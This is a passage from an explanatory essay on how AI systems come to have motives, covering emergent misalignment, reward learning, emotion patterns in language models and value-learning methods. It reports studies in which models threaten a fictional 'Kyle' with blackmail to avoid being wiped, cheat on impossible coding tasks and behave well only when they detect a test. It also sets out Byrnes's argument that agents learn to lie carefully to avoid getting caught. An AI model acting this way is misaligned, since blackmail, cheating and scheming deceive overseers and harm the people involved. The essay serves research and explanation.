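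On this evidence, a few thousand bad examples select a malicious character that the model had already learned from human writing, rather than building a new one. At least on standard tests, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that some misalignment can remain after further training on good conversations. After 10,000 such examples, a model answered ordinary questions well but still occasionally gave misaligned answers when asked to format them as code.

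### Good conduct that spreads

If a narrow set of bad examples can worsen a model's general conduct, a narrow set of good ones might improve it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and generated realistic conversations that called for them, each with written criteria for a good answer. These conversations made up 5% of a model's otherwise standard reinforcement learning.

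This model did better than one with only the standard training on 44 of 53 tests of safety and usefulness, and its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. It did significantly worse on three. When the researchers limited the new conversations to health, the resulting model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 14% to 40%.

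In another control, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the original conversations from many subjects but rewarded the model for general helpfulness. This model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they compared, while the model rewarded for good traits improved on seven. The improvement therefore depended on what the researchers rewarded, and practice with difficult situations was not enough.

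This is the kind of transfer across tasks that Glazer and colleagues sought with their common-sense reward. But Jagadeesh and colleagues named the traits and wrote the criteria rather than learning the reward from anyone's behaviour, so their experiment supports describing good conduct explicitly as much as it supports implicit transfer.

The improvement also seemed hard to remove. After further training on bad medical advice, the improved model's score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not gone through any of this reinforcement learning. The standard part of that training may therefore explain some of the difference.

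### Human-like motives that nobody trained

Language models also show signs of motives that their developers did not try to teach. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, human-like behaviour seems to be the default, and the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that lacked it. Marks and colleagues report that Claude expresses distress when users keep asking for harmful content, although they know of nothing in its post-training that would directly encourage this.

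In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such expressions are connected to anything that affects what a model does. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters with 171 different emotions, and recorded the internal activity typical of each emotion. These patterns responded to meaning as well as to particular words. For instance, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the patterns changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

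The researchers then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into ratings like those used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, while strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. Some emotion patterns also affected how often the model cheated on tasks or used blackmail.

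These patterns influence the model's choices, which is part of what emotions do in people. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that this doesn't imply that the model feels anything. They also found no lasting internal state corresponding to a mood.

In the blackmail tests, a model threatens Kyle to avoid being wiped. In the reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues published, the model had been told to serve American interests and reasoned that it could no longer do so if it were decommissioned. On that reading, what looks like self-preservation is only a means to an assigned goal.

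Kutasov and colleagues favour another explanation, that the model treats the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as such stories usually go. Science fiction contains many AI systems that turn on their makers. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a test when the AI had a name other than Claude, and that training on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misconduct. Marks and colleagues give another example. They gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about a secret goal that it must not reveal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". This goal is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and they find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged it.

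If fiction is the source, changing what models read about AI should change their conduct. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues this and describes how models tend to revert to behaviour learned in pretraining. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published two months later, reports a test with less encouraging results. Researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another copy on the same number of documents about AI systems that behave badly. The documents included the systems' reasons for their behaviour. The researchers then trained both copies with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, with no safety training.

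The two copies differed as expected on questions similar to the documents. They scored about the same on five of seven broader conversational tests. On tests where the models acted as agents, neither differed significantly from a copy trained without such documents. However, the copy trained on good examples behaved better on blackmail. OpenAI also warns that training on text about AI safety might only make a model better at detecting tests. A model that behaves well because it detects a test could behave differently in real use.

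A model that can send email could really blackmail someone while continuing a story, so the behaviour can be harmful even if it is role-play. But role-play affects what the behaviour shows about the model's motives. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network only simulates a character, or has aims of its own and plays the character to serve them. Ordinary conversations would often look the same either way.

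Ward and colleagues' test could separate some of these explanations. The researchers could assure the model that its replacement will serve American interests just as well, then see whether it still threatens Kyle. If it does, concern for the assigned goal can't be the whole reason. But a model that treats the situation as fiction might take the assurance as part of the plot, and one that recognises a test might respond to what it thinks the researchers want.

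## Building motives in by design instead of learning them

An engineer who wants a careful machine could try to build in whatever makes people cautious, rather than rely on the machine to pick up caution from examples of careful conduct. Or she could name the values she wants, such as safety and speed, and have the machine learn what they mean in practice. Both approaches require her to specify more about motives than Hussenot and colleagues wanted to, but the machine might behave better in situations the examples don't cover.

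### Rewards for thoughts

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues for looking at the source of human motives. He starts from the brain's innate reward function, which covers dozens of things besides pain and hunger. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly describes a brain in which one part learns and another part trains it. Rewards for survival or reproduction would come too late to teach an animal anything, so animals evolved rewards for intermediate things, such as food and warmth.

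Byrnes argues that some of these rewards depend on thoughts. Evolution could give a brain a circuit that responds to the sight of a spider, but not one that detects a spider behind the sofa. If only the sight felt bad, people would learn to close their eyes. Byrnes proposes that the reward system also responds to beliefs that resemble the sight, so that thinking a spider is nearby feels bad too. Similarly, someone who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment gets a reward at that moment, although nothing around her has changed.

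Byrnes thinks the most important of these rewards is the pleasure of other people's approval, which people can also get by imagining that approval. This would explain why most people take some pride in following rules when nobody is watching.

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, and not on what the agent is thinking. Almost all reward functions in machine learning are behaviorist, though some curiosity rewards, such as random network distillation, depend on the agent's own prediction errors. Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) produces behaviorist rewards because a demonstration records only states and actions. Even Hussenot and colleagues' exploration bonus used only the history of what the agent had seen and done.

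Byrnes expects behaviorist rewards to lead eventually to agents that scheme, meaning that they seem cooperative while looking for chances to misbehave. A penalty for lying applies only to lies that someone detects, so in practice it penalizes getting caught. Suppose an agent gains 1 point from a lie and loses 10 if caught. If supervisors catch 60% of clumsy lies and 1% of careful ones, a clumsy lie earns 1 − 6 = −5 points on average, and a careful one earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Honesty earns 0, so the agent scores highest by lying carefully. Someone who feels bad at the thought of deceiving a friend would be reluctant to tell even the careful lie.

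Rewards that depend on thoughts could have the same weakness. A program that reads an agent's thoughts will sometimes misread them, and training could then favour deceptive thoughts that the program misses. Byrnes accepts that this argument applies to at least some such rewards.

### Whether imitation can carry human drives

Machines might acquire these drives by copying people who have them. Byrnes grants that language models, shaped largely by imitating people, already act to some extent as if they wanted approval, but is unsure whether this would last as they become more powerful. Human children don't settle whether copying is enough, because in Byrnes's view they don't learn by pure copying. A language model can output the word it predicts, but a child who predicts what her mother will say still has to work out how to move her own tongue and larynx to say it. *Why we should expect ruthless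 sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, concludes that people never imitate in the way language models do. On this account, children copy adults because innate rewards make them want to. The children who copied a useless step in Horner and Whiten's experiment may be an example, if they wanted to do things the accepted way.

If Anyone Builds It's *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* adds that predicting an angry person's words doesn't make a model angry. An actress who plays an angry woman has at least been angry before, but we have no such reason to attribute anger to the model. There is some evidence on each side. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion patterns influence a model's choices. But Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) found that four models, including one trained to emulate participants in experiments, chose goals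 quite differently from people.

Byrnes accepts that language models are not ruthless by default, since the people they imitate mostly aren't, but worries about what happens as systems go beyond imitation. A machine can also achieve difficult things by searching for actions that bring about an outcome, which Byrnes calls consequentialism. Such a search can turn a harmless aim, like making someone happy, into a plan to drug them.

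To show why imitation might not last, Byrnes imagines millions of language models in a sealed simulation for the equivalent of thousands of years. If the models developed new sciences in that time, as people have, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that they would have to choose based on whether the ideas work, because otherwise errors would accumulate. Over the centuries, this selection would leave little of the original human text's influence.

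A commenter replied that systems built from imitation might keep human-like goals while they get better at pursuing them. The commenter argued that people in the box would also have to select ideas by results, but their social instincts would keep most of them from becoming ruthless. If a model has picked up similar instincts from human writing, they might guide what it learns next. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate Joe before and after he spends a month studying a new branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate how Joe learns.

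The commenter also objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language model training. This weakens Byrnes's claim that the models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, but it makes the worry about ruthlessness more relevant. Experiments on language models don't settle whether that worry is justified. Reinforcement learning weakened the values that Baines and colleagues had taught with documents, but the good traits that Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded were hard to remove.

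### Drives that might appear anyway

Some drives may arise without anyone copying them or building them in. An agent that seldom receives a reward has to explore to learn anything, and an agent can pursue almost any goal better if it stays intact and keeps its options open. A capable learner might therefore become curious and protect itself. People may learn to fear death in a similar way, since babies have no concept of it.

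This is plausible for curiosity, but less so for concern for others. Byrnes points out that people sometimes take revenge even when it ruins all their other plans, so they can't simply have worked out that revenge is useful. People with very different social drives, including sociopaths, can also be equally competent. A machine could presumably invent a better solar cell without any sense of fairness.

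A motive's usefulness also matters only if training rewards it. In a discussion in *Nature less than nurture for AIs*, one participant suggests that machines would learn to play because play is useful, which is why it evolved. The other replies that a model trained to predict video would ignore even a built-in hunger signal, because hunger doesn't help it predict the next frame.

Self-preservation also differs from the caution a designer would want to pass on. A self-driving car that learned to protect itself would avoid crashes that damage it, but might not slow down for a cyclist.

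### Rewards that evolution would select

If useful drives are innate, a search that imitates evolution should find them. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by looking for the reward function that makes a learner most successful over its whole life:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here h is everything that happens in the life of an agent that learns from reward r, F(h) is its fitness, and the average is over many environments. The agent tries to maximise r and has no access to F.

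In one experiment, the agent lived in a 3 × 3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm was at the end of one corridor, and when the agent ate it, a new one appeared at the end of another. The agent could see a worm only when it was on the same square. Fitness was the number of worms the agent ate in 10,000 steps.

| What the agent received rewards for | Worms eaten, on average |
|---|---|
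| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it acted at random) | 60.5 |
| Mostly actions it had not taken recently, and a little for eating | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did worst, although fitness depended only on eating. It planned as if its current observation contained all the relevant information, so it kept predicting food where it had found some before, and got stuck. The best reward function gave eating a weight of 0.147 and 1 − 1/c a weight of 0.989, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action in the same place after ten steps therefore earned a reward of about 0.89, six times the reward for eating.

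The result shows how a creature could evolve to explore for its own sake. But the researchers included the measure of recency because they expected exploration to help, and the search only had to find the weights. The experiment shows that a curiosity reward can be useful, but not that evolution or a computer would produce one from scratch.

The best reward also depends on the learner. Singh and colleagues write that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to make up for an agent's limitations. An agent that remembered which corridors it had just checked would have less need for a novelty reward. A copy of the human reward system might likewise produce unfamiliar motives in a machine with different strengths and weaknesses. Byrnes also worries that machines won't grow up in a human body or a human society. They might feel something like compassion for other machines and none for people.

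### Whether there is a human reward function to copy

Nobody can yet write down the human reward system. Byrnes has sketched a brain circuit that might underlie compassion and spite, but says many details are missing and has strong doubts about whether a reward for approval would work in a machine. Designers would also need to get the strength of each drive right, since people with extremely strong or weak drives often have serious problems.

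Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, raises the more basic question of whether humans have a single reward function to learn. Researchers widely accept that people learn what to value through several brain systems, and these may use different reward functions. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of how people choose, in which case they may not have reward functions at all.

Butlin mainly asks whether a machine that serves people should aim to give them lives that score highly on their innate rewards. Such a life could be good in many ways, with food, little pain, good friends if social rewards require real relationships, and knowledge if learning is rewarding. However, if reward is a signal inside the brain, electrical stimulation could supply it without any of these things. This is a strong objection to treating reward as a measure of a good life, but not to building compassion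 into a machine, because a compassionate machine could care about people's friendships as well as their reward signals.

Even an exact copy of human rewards would not fully determine a machine's motives. Many people avoid addictive drugs that would be very rewarding, because they don't want to become addicted. Byrnes uses this example to show that what a learner comes to want can conflict with its innate rewards. We may admire this in people, but a designer who relied on those rewards to set a machine's motives would have lost control of them.

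### Naming values and learning their weights

The other proposal starts from values that people can name. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the problem in two. An algorithm first learns what each value means in a particular setting, which they call its grounding. It then learns how much weight a particular person gives to each value. Her reward function is the weighted sum

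$$R(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, R_i(s,a)$$

where R_i measures how well an action serves value i, and w_i is the weight she gives that value.

In the paper's example, a traveller chooses between a short route through a congested city centre and a longer one by motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency matters twice as much to her, the totals are 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 for the city and 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 for the motorway. She therefore takes the motorway, even though it is less efficient and she cares more about efficiency.

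To learn the groundings, the algorithm compares pairs of routes on one value at a time. Each comparison includes how much better one route is, because the order alone would not show whether a gain in sustainability makes up for a loss of time. For sustainability, a gap of 0.8 between the two routes becomes a score of 0.69 for the motorway, where 0.5 means a tie. IRL then infers the weights from the person's behaviour.

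Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated agents. In the first test, firefighters in a burning high-rise balanced professionalism against proximity, defined here as saving as many lives as possible, even at great risk. The learned groundings ranked about 99% of pairs of action sequences correctly, and the algorithm recovered the weights almost exactly, estimating 0.4 and 0.6 as 0.401 and 0.601, for example.

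The second test used part of Shanghai's road network and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The algorithm reproduced every agent's choice of routes but sometimes got the weights wrong.

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's true weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Weights the algorithm inferred | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

This agent gave no weight to sustainability, but faster roads also used less fuel, so its routes partly resembled those of someone who valued it. Naming the values therefore makes it easier to see when different motives could explain the same choices, though it doesn't remove the ambiguity. Anyone can read the weights and check whether saving time and saving fuel ever favoured different routes in the data. Mistaking a preference for speed for a concern about sustainability could matter in an electric car, which may use less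 energy on a slow road than on a motorway.

The conditions were favourable because the algorithm received each agent's complete policy, not just a sample of its trips, and a program generated the comparisons from the true rewards. The method also assumes that everyone agrees on what each value means, and that agents consider anything else only to break ties. Real travellers may disagree about what counts as comfortable, and other concerns, such as getting to an appointment on time, may affect their choices even when there is no tie.

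### Why people hold the values they do

A list of weights shows how much someone cares about sustainability but not why, and the reason may matter when circumstances change. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives an example from American law, which once held that landowners controlled the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, it was unclear whether they could forbid flights. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Nobody could have settled the question from a record of what landowners wanted before aeroplanes existed, but someone who knew why people valued owning land could see that high-altitude flights would do landowners little harm.

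Sotala defines human values as concepts that summarize situations in which a person has been rewarded, and that she has come to value for their own sake. The feelings attached to a concept reflect how good or bad she expects such situations to be. For instance, someone who grew up with warm family dinners may come to value hospitality, and may keep valuing it after she stops enjoying the dinners.

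A machine built on this definition would first learn what a person finds rewarding, then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank possible outcomes. It could also check its own plans against the map. For example, it should not rewrite her brain to make her easier to please if she would hate the idea. Sotala admits that the theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, such as an addict's desire to quit. Some of Butlin's doubts also apply to the theory, because it assumes that reinforcement learning describes the brain well.

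de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, focuses on how values support one another. de Font-Reaulx doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, but has never had an opportunity to show this by running away from one. We can still infer it, even about a stranger, because scorpions threaten things that almost everyone values, such as health. The value of an outcome o is

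$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where r(o) is its value for its own sake, and Impact measures how much the person expects o to change her prospects for another outcome x_i that she cares about.

Suppose Miriam counts having flu as a loss of 100 and believes that a vaccine will reduce her risk from 20% to 5%. Her expected loss falls from 20 to 5, so being vaccinated is worth 15 to her, even if it has no value in itself. An ordinary IRL algorithm might infer that she values vaccination in itself, and it then could not infer that she would also value washing her hands during an outbreak.

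This structure nearly meets Ward and colleagues' requirement for a shared reason. If someone guaranteed that Miriam couldn't catch flu, the vaccine's impact would fall to zero and she would stop wanting it.

However, the links have to be right, and de Font-Reaulx proposes a formula without testing it on data. Slowing down reduces the risk of both an injury and a fine, so the formula can represent either fear without showing which one the wet-road driver has. Someone also has to decide how a machine should handle false beliefs, such as whether it should buy cigarettes for a man who smokes only because he thinks smoking is harmless.

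People's accounts of their reasons are not always reliable either. Sotala describes research by psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which people condemned a fictional case of incest and gave reasons the story had ruled out, such as the risk of birth defects. Haidt concluded that people usually judge first and find reasons afterwards. If so, some values may rest directly on a feeling, and a machine that always looked for a further purpose behind them would infer one that doesn't exist.

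### What each approach needs and how it fails

Implicit transfer asks the least of designers in advance, but it still needs assumptions about how people turn what they want into action.

| Approach | What designers need beforehand | What they can inspect | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a reward from behaviour | Varied demonstrations and a model of how people choose | Often only a network with no labels | The reward favours a habit or something that accompanies the motive |
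| Copying innate rewards | A theory of human drives detailed enough to program | The reward code, but not what the agent will learn to want | Familiar drives grow into unfamiliar motives |
| Naming values | A list of values and examples of what each one means | The weight on each value | The list omits something, or a label doesn't mean what it seems to |

The labels are the main attraction of naming values, but they can mislead. If the experts who explain "safety" to a machine always rate the slower of two drives as safer, the machine may learn that safety means driving slowly. Its designers would then be reassured to see a high weight on "safety", although the car might crawl along a motorway and cause a crash. They would have to test what the machine has learned "safety" to mean in unusual situations, just as they would test a reward with no labels.

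Copying innate rewards may be the hardest approach to check early, because an agent has to learn from them for a long time before anyone knows what motives they produce. A learned reward or a named value can be tested in a few new situations. But if Byrnes is right that behaviorist rewards teach agents to avoid getting caught, a learned reward or a named value will have that weakness too, unless it also depends on what the agent is thinking.

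### Combining design and learning

Few systems rely only on built-in motives or only on learned ones. In value-system learning, people name the values and the algorithm learns their meanings and weights. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built in a social motive and let a caregiver determine what it favoured. Several of the driving systems explicitly penalised collisions but learned habits or reactions from people.

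Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, offer a framework for such mixtures. It addresses the risk that robots exploring on their own will waste time on interesting but useless things, or search through someone's bag. In their terms, a purpose is what people want from the robot, and a desire is the robot's internal version of it. A desire that designers program directly is a "need", such as keeping the battery charged, and one that the robot learns from its user is a "mission", such as sorting fruit into different containers. Learning a mission still requires something built in, for example a need that leads the robot to find out what its user wants.

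This division of labour is sensible because designers can program the few things that every robot should do, and users can convey the rest without writing code. But Baldassarre and colleagues list the match between purposes and desires as an open problem, and for missions it is much the same problem that IRL faces. A user may keep bananas and pears in separate bowls for tidiness, or because ripe bananas make pears ripen faster. A robot that has learned to use separate bowls will satisfy a user who wants tidiness wherever it puts them, but it will disappoint a user who is worried about ripening if it puts the bowls side by side.
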